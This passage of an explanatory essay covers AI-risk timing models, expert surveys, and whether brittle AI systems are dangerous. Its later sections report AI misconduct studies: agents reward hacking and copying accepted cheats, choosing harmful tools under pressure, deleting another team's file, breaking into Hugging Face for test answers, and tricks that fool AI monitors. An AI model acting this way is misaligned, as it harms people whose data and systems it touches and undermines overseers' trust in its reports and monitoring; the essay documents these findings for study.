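All but the last of these improvements depend on people doing research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how much depends on whether that research works. The paper models a company during the last stage before AI dominates top human experts. At full speed, this stage takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, both figures taken from the AI Futures Project. A regulator wants to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling of about 1%, but a rival will catch up after 12 months of delay, so the stage can last at most 30 months.

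Without protection, the final model's danger would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it nearly six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, this would take at least 17.2 months if the company devoted all its computing power to safety. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as that, even 30 months of doing only safety research would not be enough. Nobody has measured how productive it is. If it is productive, a modest delay can greatly reduce the risk. In Gan's scenario, a company can cut the risk from 75% to 8% by doing safety research first and then resuming development.

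Gan also uses Bostrom's distinction between step hazard and state hazard to show how an idle pause can do harm. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a more capable model, and state hazard is the danger of having the present model in use, which builds up month by month. If a company pauses and uses all its computing power to serve customers, it still has to take the same steps later with no better protection, and its present model can go wrong in the meantime, so the total risk rises. This matters less for the delay that brittle networks caused in the 2010s, because those networks posed little state hazard. Wasting those years would mostly have left the eventual risk unchanged.

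The timing of a delay also matters. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, distinguishes the years before anyone can build general AI from a pause between having it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to progress at a moderate rate in the first period, then very quickly for some weeks or months once researchers can study the real system and use it to help them, and then to slow again as the easier problems run out. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to move quickly towards general AI and then be ready to pause briefly before deploying it.

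If Bostrom is right, delay caused by technical limits is less useful, because a year in which nobody knows how to build general AI does less for safety than a year spent with a finished system that nobody has released. This is close to LeCun's point about the turbojet. But companies may not get a year between finishing a system and releasing it. Bostrom notes that the leading company is currently only a few months ahead, so a company that paused alone would soon lose its lead. The early years might then be worth using even if each achieves less, because there may be little time later.

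### How delay can raise the risk

Delay can also make AI more dangerous when it arrives. Suppose deep learning lacks one crucial idea, and computing becomes cheaper while researchers look for it. If the price halves every three years (an illustrative figure), a system that would have cost $10 billion in computing in 2035 would cost about $10 million in 2065. Researchers call this buildup of cheap, powerful computers a hardware overhang.

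McAleese thinks an overhang would be harmful on balance. More organisations could afford to build superintelligence, including some too small to pay for a safety team. Competition would be fiercer, and governments would find it harder to monitor them all or get them to agree. In the worst case, anyone could build superintelligence on a personal computer. Bostrom adds that AI might improve explosively once work resumed, before people had got used to weaker systems.

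In the thirty-year example, suppose these pressures raise the conditional risk by 1% a year while safety work cuts it by 2%. The eventual risk then falls to 7.4% instead of 5.5%. If the pressures raise the conditional risk by 3% a year, the eventual risk climbs to about 13%, so the delay increases it. McAleese proposes slowing the development of computer hardware as well, so that the first organisations able to build superintelligence are still few, visible and well funded. Brittleness is a flaw in how networks learn, so it doesn't stop chips from getting cheaper.

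Bostrom lists many other ways a pause might backfire. Developers could move to less scrupulous countries or work in secret, military projects could continue under an exemption, and governments could build an oppressive system to enforce the ban. Most of these objections concern a pause that governments impose, and there is no ban to evade if the delay happens because nobody knows how to build general AI. But Bostrom also lists the risk that a pause would discredit people who gave early warnings and make others less willing to listen later, and a long technical delay could do the same.

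Progress can also be late without being gradual. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies existential risk, thinks gradual progress would help because people would see the danger for themselves in existing systems. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he believes this could eventually allow the United States and China to agree not to build superintelligence. If progress accelerates sharply instead, the first company to get AI to improve itself could gain an overwhelming lead, and others would have more reason to race. Deep learning might run into a limit that slows it steadily for decades, which would give people the kind of warning Ord hopes for. It might instead stall for thirty years until someone finds the missing idea, and then improve very fast on cheap computers, which would delay dangerous AI without giving that warning.

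Vinding, in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, expects something like the gradual path. He thinks machines will keep overtaking people at one task after another. He doubts that any system will suddenly appear with all of a person's mental abilities, because the mind has so many separate parts. He still agrees that people should prepare for high-stakes outcomes.

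### Other dangers and the people alive now

The sum for eventual risk counts only catastrophes that AI causes. A safe superintelligence might help prevent others, so delaying it could prolong our exposure to them. McAleese used estimates from Ord's book *The Precipice* to compare these other risks with the risk from AI. Natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage together add about 0.003 percentage points of existential risk a year. Engineered pandemics and other future technologies add about 8% over the century, which is close to Ord's 10% for AI. McAleese concluded that if these other risks were larger than the risk from AI, or growing, it might be safer to hurry.

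But the totals aren't enough to decide this, because McAleese's own test is whether a year of delay removes more risk than it adds. If the 8% risk from other dangers is spread evenly over a century, it adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year, while he expects a year of research to remove a full percentage point. On those figures, delay easily passes the test, and would fail only if research slowed down a great deal or the other dangers came all at once.

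In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) finds that it is best to stop waiting once another year of safety progress would reduce the risk from deployment by no more than that year's background risk. In the thirty-year example, with a background risk of 0.1% a year, this happens after about 37 years, when the conditional risk has fallen from 10% to about 4.7%. Binder was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational.

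Bostrom's 2026 paper asks a different question, which is what timing would give people who are already alive the longest and best lives. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by curing disease and ageing. If the only choice were between launching now and never, a launch would increase life expectancy at any risk of extinction below about 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is about 42. When people can also wait for safety to improve, his formula for the best delay is

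best delay = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p*₀ is the risk from launching immediately, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after it. If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best.

Bostrom also considers discounting, which means giving less weight to a year of life the later it comes. Working through his model for a few cases gives these delays:

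| Risk at the start | Yearly fall in risk | No discounting | 3% discounting | 3% discounting, life twice as good afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | none | none | none |
| 50% | 2% | none | 21.6 years | none |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |

The first row uses the same figures as the thirty-year example, where the recommended wait under Binder's rule was 37 years. Under Bostrom's model it is zero. The results differ because Binder's rule, as applied above, includes only existential catastrophes, whereas Bostrom's model also includes ordinary deaths. In the second row, waiting 30 years would cut the risk from 50% to 27%, but at Bostrom's death rate more than half the people now alive would die in the meantime. A delay can therefore lower the eventual risk and still be worse overall for people now alive.

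Discounting can lengthen or shorten the best delay. In the second row, it changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting more than 20 years, because the extra centuries of life are mostly far off and lose much of their weight, while the danger of dying soon loses almost none. But if life after a successful launch would be much better as well as longer, discounting becomes a reason to launch sooner. In the third row, when life afterwards is twice as good, the best delay is 9.2 years without discounting and 6.7 years with it.

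People can also discount the catastrophe itself. At 3% a year, a 10% risk in 2065 counts for about as much as a 4% risk in 2035, even though its probability is still 10%. Stopping the count at 2050 is an extreme version of discounting, since it gives a catastrophe full weight in 2049 and none in 2051. Someone may have reasons for caring less about later people, but those reasons would have to come from ethics, not from the limits of deep learning.

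Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for speeding AI up, a position he calls "abhorrent". One commenter expected people to quote the paper loosely in favour of acceleration, even though it says it supports no particular policy. Both concerns are reasonable, because people will repeat the headline figure of 97% more often than the assumptions behind it. In a note to the forum version, Bostrom said he had also planned to analyse what timing would minimise existential risk, but had left this for later work that "might never get done". An earlier paper of his, from 2003, did consider future generations, and found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made an existential catastrophe less likely.

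## What surveys and forecasting studies show about the disagreement

Sceptics of the 2010s often argued in the same article that advanced AI was far off and that it would be harmless, so it is hard to tell how much of their confidence came from each claim. Several research groups have tried to find out by asking sceptics and people worried about AI for probabilities and dates.

### Eight weeks of argument in 2023

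In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This was an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The eleven sceptics were nine "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and two subject experts. The eleven worried participants were all subject experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common.

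The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute the changes in their forecasts to the arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably explains little of the gap.

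The participants also forecast several related events:

| Forecast | Median sceptic | Median worried participant |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Date when AI displaces humans as the main force in events | 2450 | 2045 |

"Powerful AI" here means AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work. If a catastrophe requires powerful AI, dividing the first row by the second gives the risk of catastrophe if powerful AI is developed, which is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried group. These figures are rough because the median person on one question need not be the median person on the other. On these figures, the two groups disagree almost entirely about how dangerous powerful AI would be. The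 sceptics' low risk estimates did not rely on the limits of deep learning delaying powerful AI until the next century.

In the longer-range forecasts, the disagreement looks much more like one about timing. The two groups nearly agreed about severe harm over 1,000 years, but the sceptics expected AI to displace humans 405 years later than the other group did. The sceptics could expect powerful AI this century and still give such a late date, because AI that is better than people at most cognitive work might still need them for the rest. Some sceptics predicted a "long tail" of tasks that only people could do, and some thought AI would need strong physical abilities before it could do severe harm. One of the main points of disagreement was how long AI would take to far surpass humans in every relevant domain.

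This gives Russell's reply some support. A sceptic who sees almost no danger this century but a 30% chance of severe harm over the next thousand years mostly expects the danger to come later. Many of the sceptics found even their own forecasts of existential catastrophe worryingly high.

But the 30% covers more outcomes than the 0.12%. Besides extinction, it includes a major fall in population and very low self-reported well-being, both of which people might recover from. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly across the thousand years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, which is nineteen times their forecast of existential catastrophe for the same period. Either they expected most of the harm in later centuries, or they expected most of it to fall short of existential catastrophe. The medians don't show which explanation is right, and only the first concerns timing.

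The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Someone who shares the sceptics' views on these points would expect a lower risk even if superintelligence arrived in 2045. The sceptics' late date for superintelligence may also explain some of their confidence in society, since people who expect centuries of warning can reasonably expect a better response.

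### What would change their minds

The institute asked both groups for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts most. One of the best questions was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, the participants' forecasts implied that the answer would narrow the 22.7-point gap between the groups by only 1.2 percentage points, or about 5%.

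Progress in many other AI capabilities mattered even less. If that is right, showing whether deep learning had overcome its brittleness would have done little to convert the sceptics or reassure the worried group. The sceptics wanted to see real systems do dangerous things or seek power, while the worried group cared more about whether alignment research was succeeding.

The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. In a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history will need a longer argument than someone who predicts more of the same. Another agreed but thought this did not excuse the argument's length, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and this one had failed to persuade people chosen for their good predictions. That is a reasonable point against confidence in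 the 20% forecast, but weaker support for the 0.12% forecast, because the institute left open how much accuracy about 2030 should increase trust in a forecast for 2100.

More recent forecasts show little disagreement about dates between experts and superforecasters in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts from April and May 2026 of when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These dates don't reflect any disagreement about whether it will happen this century.

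Forecasting studies can separate views about timing from views about danger more cleanly by fixing the date and asking what would follow. METR (2025) and the institute tried this in a pilot with eight experts and ten superforecasters. One question supposed that AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, and asked how likely AI progress would then be to speed up more than threefold. Different answers can't reflect disagreement about when AI will match the researchers, because everyone was asked to assume the same date.

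### What AI researchers thought of Russell's argument

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences about an argument Russell made in 2014. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the wording. The argument combines his points about faulty objectives and self-preservation with the claim that a system whose objective covers only some of the things people care about will often push the others to extremes. AI Impacts asked whether this was an important problem, how valuable it was to work on "today, compared to other problems in AI", and how hard it was.

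| Survey | At least a moderately important problem | Less valuable to work on today than other problems | Smallest possible share who thought both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 70% | 63% | 33% |
| 2022 | 82% | 40% | 22% |
| 2023 | 86% | about 30% | about 16% |

The last column follows from the other two. Since 70% and 63% add up to 133%, at least 33% of the researchers in 2016 must have thought both that Russell had identified an important problem and that other work was a better use of time.

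That had become much less common by 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 54% of respondents called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems. About 39% considered it as valuable to work on as other problems, and the rest split almost evenly between more and less valuable. These answers are now three years old. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

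It is tempting to read the 2016 figures as a vote for "too early", but AI Impacts did not ask for reasons. Some researchers may have thought advanced AI was too distant. Others may have agreed with Ng that they didn't know how to work on the problem productively, or simply thought that other problems in AI were more pressing. A researcher can also rank a problem below others and still want more people to work on it. In the same 2016 survey, 49% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and by 2023 this had risen to 70%. (AI Impacts defined safety research broadly, so it included much more than Russell's problem.)

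Changes in the expected date of HLMI explain the change in opinion poorly. From 2016 to 2022, the share of respondents who thought the work less valuable fell by 23 percentage points, although the median forecast for HLMI moved only from 2061 to 2060. Over the next year, the forecast moved 13 years earlier, but the share fell by only about ten more points. If the main objection had been that HLMI was far off, the share should have fallen more in the second period. Different people answered each time, so this is not conclusive. But it fits the idea that researchers had found more useful work to do, which would answer Ng's objection about productive work even if HLMI were no closer.

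AI Impacts also asked about danger without fixing a date. Respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and say how good or bad its long-run effects would be. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in all three surveys. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some researchers how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and asked others how likely this was within 100 years. Both medians were 5%. Unlike the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, the typical researcher does not seem to place most of the danger in later centuries, though respondents may have paid little attention to the time limit.

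### Field's survey of 111 experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked about the inference that Russell rejected. Of 111 AI experts, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "is too far away to be worth worrying about". Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

That statement combines a forecast with a conclusion. Someone like Russell, who in 2016 thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away but worried about it anyway, would have had to disagree. So the 42% who agreed accepted that a distant date means there is no need to worry, and those who disagreed may have expected very different dates.

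Two other answers suggest that experts can have doubts about deep learning and still be concerned about AI risk. 27% of the experts agreed that existing machine learning methods can produce AGI, while 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least half must therefore have agreed with the second statement but not the first. Some may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI, such as those that people cause by misusing weaker systems.

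Field also found that experts who thought AGI too distant to worry about were somewhat more likely to think that people exaggerate catastrophic risks (a correlation of 0.33, where 1 is perfect), that people can always switch off a badly behaved AI (0.23), and that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own (0.22). Even in the first case, the answer about distance accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the answer about exaggerated risks, so many experts hold one view without the other.

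Field suspected that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. 63% of the experts had never heard of, or knew only the name of, "instrumental convergence", the usual term for the idea behind Russell's point about self-preservation. Experts who knew the idea better were less likely to believe that people can always switch a system off (−0.30). Unfamiliarity may therefore help explain confidence in the off switch, but it had no statistically significant relation to the belief that AGI is too distant to worry about.

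The direction of causation is also unclear, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample and could account for a good part of the correlation, since they know the vocabulary and were worried enough to choose the work.

An experiment within the survey gives little support to the unfamiliarity explanation. Field randomly assigned each expert to read an extract from one of four texts: Russell's 2014 essay, two other warnings about technology, or a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Readers found Russell's extract the most convincing, but none of the texts changed their beliefs by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Reading a short extract also gives someone much less familiarity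 with a field than studying it would.

The sample also limits the other results. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. The list also included roughly 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the fellowship that supported the survey. Even if the 111 respondents had been a random sample, the 42% figure would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

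### Who answers, and how the question is put

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American society for AI researchers, declined to take part in AI Impacts' 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions reflected the outlook of people who already feared existential risk. He had a point, because anyone who doubts that HLMI will ever exist must assume it will to answer the question about its effects. That assumption helps separate how dangerous HLMI would be from when it might arrive, but the resulting 5% is the risk if HLMI is built, and reporting it without that condition overstates what the researchers said.

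If other researchers stayed away for similar reasons, the answers will exaggerate concern. Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part in 2023. In its FAQ, AI Impacts replies that the invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", that it offered $50 for taking part, and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Its strongest point is that researchers who had hardly thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or a similar loss of power, so people already committed to worrying about AI can't alone account for that figure. The views of the other 85% are still unknown, and the known biases do not all exaggerate concern. Researchers who had studied in Asia replied less often than average, but those who did reply expected HLMI sooner and gave a higher median risk of extinction.

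Question wording is a bigger problem for measuring disagreement about dates. Grace and colleagues found that researchers gave a median date of 2047 when asked about machines that could do every task, and 2116 when asked about machines that could do every occupation, though the two should be nearly the same event. In both 2022 and 2023, researchers also gave a higher median probability to extinction or disempowerment from a failure to control AI (10%) than from AI advances of any kind (5%). The first is a special case of the second, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, but AI Impacts assigned the questions at random.

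The most extreme example comes from a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute. Some college graduates saw the probabilities of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and gave their own estimates in the form "1 in X". *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) puts the resulting change in their estimates of existential risk at 750,000-fold, far larger than the roughly 170-fold gap between the sceptics and the worried group in the adversarial collaboration. AI Impacts answers that nobody seems to have replicated the result, and that a researcher who meant a minute probability would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%. Superforecasters also have much more practice with small probabilities than most college graduates. Even so, it would be unwise to read much into the exact size of any gap between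 two groups' estimates.

The choice of participants made the gap in the collaboration unusually wide. A larger tournament that the institute ran in 2022 is a better guide to how far apart forecasters and experts usually are. Grace and colleagues report that 88 superforecasters in that tournament gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the AI experts gave 3%, about eight times as high.

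## Whether a brittle system can also be dangerous

In his reply, Russell treats brittleness as evidence about when dangerous AI will arrive. Brittleness might also be evidence about how much risk advanced AI would pose once it arrives. A sceptic can argue that a system prone to odd mistakes would be bad at seizing control. Some safety researchers have argued nearly the reverse, that the learning process that makes networks brittle can also give them the wrong aims.

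### The odds of finishing a long plan

Seizing power from people who resist would presumably take many steps, and a fatal mistake in any of them would end the attempt. If each step succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, then

chance that a plan of *n* steps succeeds = *q*ⁿ

If each step of a plan has a 99% chance of success, a 100-step plan succeeds about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step plan succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. If people's resistance lowers the chance to 95% per step, the 100-step plan succeeds only 0.6% of the time.

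Real agents have behaved somewhat like this. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human work fitted the results of METR's tests fairly well. These tests measure the length of a software task by how long a person needs to complete it. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, for example from 50% to 25%. The best agent of early 2025 completed half of the tasks that take a person 59 minutes, but could reach 80% only on tasks that take 15 minutes. Ord took the pattern as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

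The formula assumes that any error makes the task fail and that the agent gets one attempt. The table keeps the 99% success rate per step but relaxes both assumptions. In the fourth column, the agent tries again after each failure unless someone catches and stops it, which happens half the time.

| Errors the agent repairs in time | 100 steps, one attempt | 100 steps, five attempts | 100 steps, retries until caught | 1,000 steps, one attempt |
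|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 90% | 54% | 0.004% |
| Half | 61% | 99% | 75% | 0.7% |
| Nine in ten | 90% | over 99.9% | 95% | 37% |

Repairing errors matters most for long plans. Retries help a great deal if failures go unnoticed, and much less if people respond to them. They don't help if the same flaw makes every attempt fail.

Agents have been getting better at recovering from mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compares failed runs by an early GPT-4 agent with failed runs by a later one, and reports that the later agent was much better at adapting to a mistake instead of repeating it. Agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback, and an agent working secretly against people might often get none.

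It is less clear whether the formula overestimates or underestimates how often agents complete long tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports results for ten models on tasks of different lengths. For one of them, Qwen3 30B, the formula predicts 33% success on the long tasks, but the model completed only 22%, apparently because one error made others more likely. The average for all ten models was higher than the formula predicts. They completed 76% of the short tasks, and the long tasks had roughly four times as many steps, so the formula gives 34% for the long tasks. The actual average was about 51%.

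In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord later withdrew the assumption of a constant failure rate. He now thinks the rate falls as a task proceeds, which would make long plans easier than the table suggests. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that the usual data can't show this. If some tasks are harder than others of the same length, agents fail the hard ones early and the easy ones remain, so the rate seems to fall even if it is constant or rising within every task. Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. In one release of METR's data, these runs were evidence against a falling rate for five leading models, but in another the result depended on how METR had obtained its human completion times. The figures for 1,000 steps could therefore be much too high or much too low.

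Even an exact formula for reliability would mainly help predict when AI becomes dangerous, since an AI too unreliable to carry out its plan can't yet cause a catastrophe. If the length of task that agents complete half the time doubles every seven months, Ord's original model implies that they will complete tasks of that length 99% of the time about four years later.

The sceptic still has one argument about conditional risk, which is that an unreliable system will probably fail visibly before it succeeds. That would give people the chance LeCun relied on to learn from small failures.

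### The agent that ran past the coin

A network that has learned a shortcut gives the right answer for the wrong reason, and an agent can learn the wrong goal in much the same way. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system to do more of whatever earned a reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

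Then they put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. During training, "go right" and "get the coin" had always earned the same points, so the agent could not learn the difference from the reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn. This is called goal misgeneralisation, when an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its makers rewarded.

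Langosco and colleagues contrast this with a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. An incompetent agent can cause accidents, but an agent that keeps its skills while pursuing a wrong goal can do as much harm as those skills allow, so making it more reliable also makes it more dangerous.

In another of their games, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. They trained it where keys were scarce and tested it where keys were plentiful. It routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. The agent had come to pursue keys as a goal, when they had been valuable only as a means. This is at least a small-scale version of what people worry AI systems will do, which is gather more resources or power than their task requires.

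The problem can be hard to see from scores alone. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent trained in the same way that got the coin in 59% of the levels where its position varied. A baseline agent got it in 55.5%, since a character running right will often hit the coin by accident, so the 59% is weak evidence of even partial success.

Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which scattering coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But these researchers already knew which feature was misleading, as Sagawa and colleagues did with their waterbirds. The developers of an agent that works among people may not know what to vary.

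The CoinRun experiment shows that a system can be trained with a correct reward, get excellent results in training, and still not learn the intended goal. It can't show how often this happens in large modern systems, or that the wrong goals would be harmful. The CoinRun agent learned to run to the right, which is harmless, and it had no model of what its makers wanted.

### The Go program with a blind spot

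In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave, Russell and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They used less than 14% of the computing power that had gone into training KataGo. Their program won more than 97% of its games when KataGo was set to play well above the level of the best human players. It still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move.

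The attacking program lost even to amateurs, but it beat KataGo by luring it into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones. Human experts learned the trick and consistently beat several superhuman programs with it. Training KataGo against the attack did not remove the underlying weakness.

KataGo's defeat gives the sceptic some support, because it shows that a system can be far better than people at a task and still lose to a trick that a beginner would see through. People might defeat a hostile AI by finding its blind spot. But Wang and colleagues could query KataGo's network as often as they liked, KataGo did not adapt to their attacks, and they could lose games without harm. Developers could search their own system for weaknesses under similar conditions, but people already facing a hostile AI might get only one attempt.

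Blind spots also help anyone attacking an AI that people depend on. If a company uses one AI system to monitor others for misconduct, a trick that fools the monitor removes that protection. The Go result doesn't show whether such flaws would help defenders or attackers more, but it is strong evidence that greater capability alone doesn't make systems robust.

### Reliability and cheating in late 2026

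Much stronger models still have uneven abilities. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on one try, but averaged 86% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. The exam consists of questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so it exaggerates how often models fail at easy things in general.

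Those five models scored 100% when one correct answer in several tries was enough. They had the ability but did not use it every time, and checking and retrying can fix that kind of unreliability. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and an agent that works through software may seldom need to count objects like mugs. But the exam consists of single questions, so it can't measure how errors accumulate in a long task.

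Good behaviour can be brittle too. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) describes tests in which agents could use a safe method that kept failing or a harmful one that worked. The agents chose the harmful method 18.6% of the time without pressure and 46.9% of the time under pressure. When the testers gave the harmful tool an innocent name, one OpenAI model's rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though they had made the tool's consequences clear. The model had apparently learned to avoid alarming words, which in training had been a good substitute for avoiding harm. Better models have since replaced these, but the result shows most directly how brittleness could raise the conditional risk, since a system might behave well throughout its safety tests but badly in the unusual situation where its behaviour matters most.

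Agents may also cheat by exploiting a flaw in how people score their work, which researchers call reward hacking. This differs from CoinRun, where the reward was correct but the agent learned the wrong goal from it. Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI systems for safety, launched its public Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the cheating test has 25 scenarios, and the testers run each variant five times. In one scenario, they asked an agent to free up space in shared storage, and it deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

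The cheating rates Gray Swan measured ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. All of these systems are deep networks, so deep learning doesn't make frequent cheating unavoidable. The rates depend on the test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, but IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports an 11% rate for it on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

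An agent with a 0.8% chance of cheating at each opportunity has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. Small chances of failure add up over many steps, which makes a long harmful plan likely to fail but also makes a long run of good behaviour unlikely. Gray Swan argues, in a report quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, that agents meet such opportunities many times a day.

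Most lapses probably do little damage. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An automatic classifier rated 79% of them negligible or minor and 3.4% severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people may be more likely to report dramatic failures.

But a small fault can matter much more in a capable agent. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to find the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Their fault was seeking a shortcut to a good score, but they were skilled enough to commit a crime to get it. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that the harm from cheating could grow even if models cheat at the same rate, because more capable models may find cheats that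 do more damage and are harder to detect (The Decoder, *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*).

Agents may not fail independently either. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% still cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject one. This is a reason to doubt Ng's 2023 assumption that other AI systems would almost certainly report or stop a rogue one, although Vaid's agents were cheating on tasks, not covering up an attempt to kill anyone.

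### Accidents and consistent wrong aims

Two systems can make the same number of mistakes and be dangerous in different ways. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates bias, the tendency to go wrong in the same way each time, from variance, the tendency to go wrong inconsistently:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose two models each get a fifth of their answers wrong. One keeps choosing the same wrong option, as though it had a wrong aim, while the other's errors are random and look more like industrial accidents. In one artificial setting, variance (the random part of the error) came to dominate as models grew larger. That favours the sceptic, since a system that keeps changing direction is unlikely to complete a long plan. But the remaining bias (the consistent part) can become more harmful even as its share of the error shrinks, because the system pursues its wrong aim more skilfully.

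A system with uneven abilities is therefore less likely to succeed at a secret plan that has to work the first time, but it is more likely to cause accidents, and its good behaviour in tests is less reassuring. Nobody has measured these effects well enough to say whether together they raise or lower the conditional risk.

Unreliability will probably protect people less as AI improves. Customers notice when an agent can't finish its work, so companies have a strong reason to fix unreliable skills. They are less likely to notice a wrong goal that produces the right results in ordinary use, as the CoinRun agent's did in every level where the coin was at the end. If companies fix the skills first, agents will become more reliable while keeping any wrong goals they have learned.

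## How much time the limits of the 2010s gave

Russell could grant in 2019 that dangerous AI was a long way off, because his argument about preparation time, unlike the sceptics' case, didn't depend on when it would arrive. Seven years later, we can compare some of that period's expectations with what happened, although AI capable of causing a catastrophe hasn't arrived and nobody knows how far off it is.

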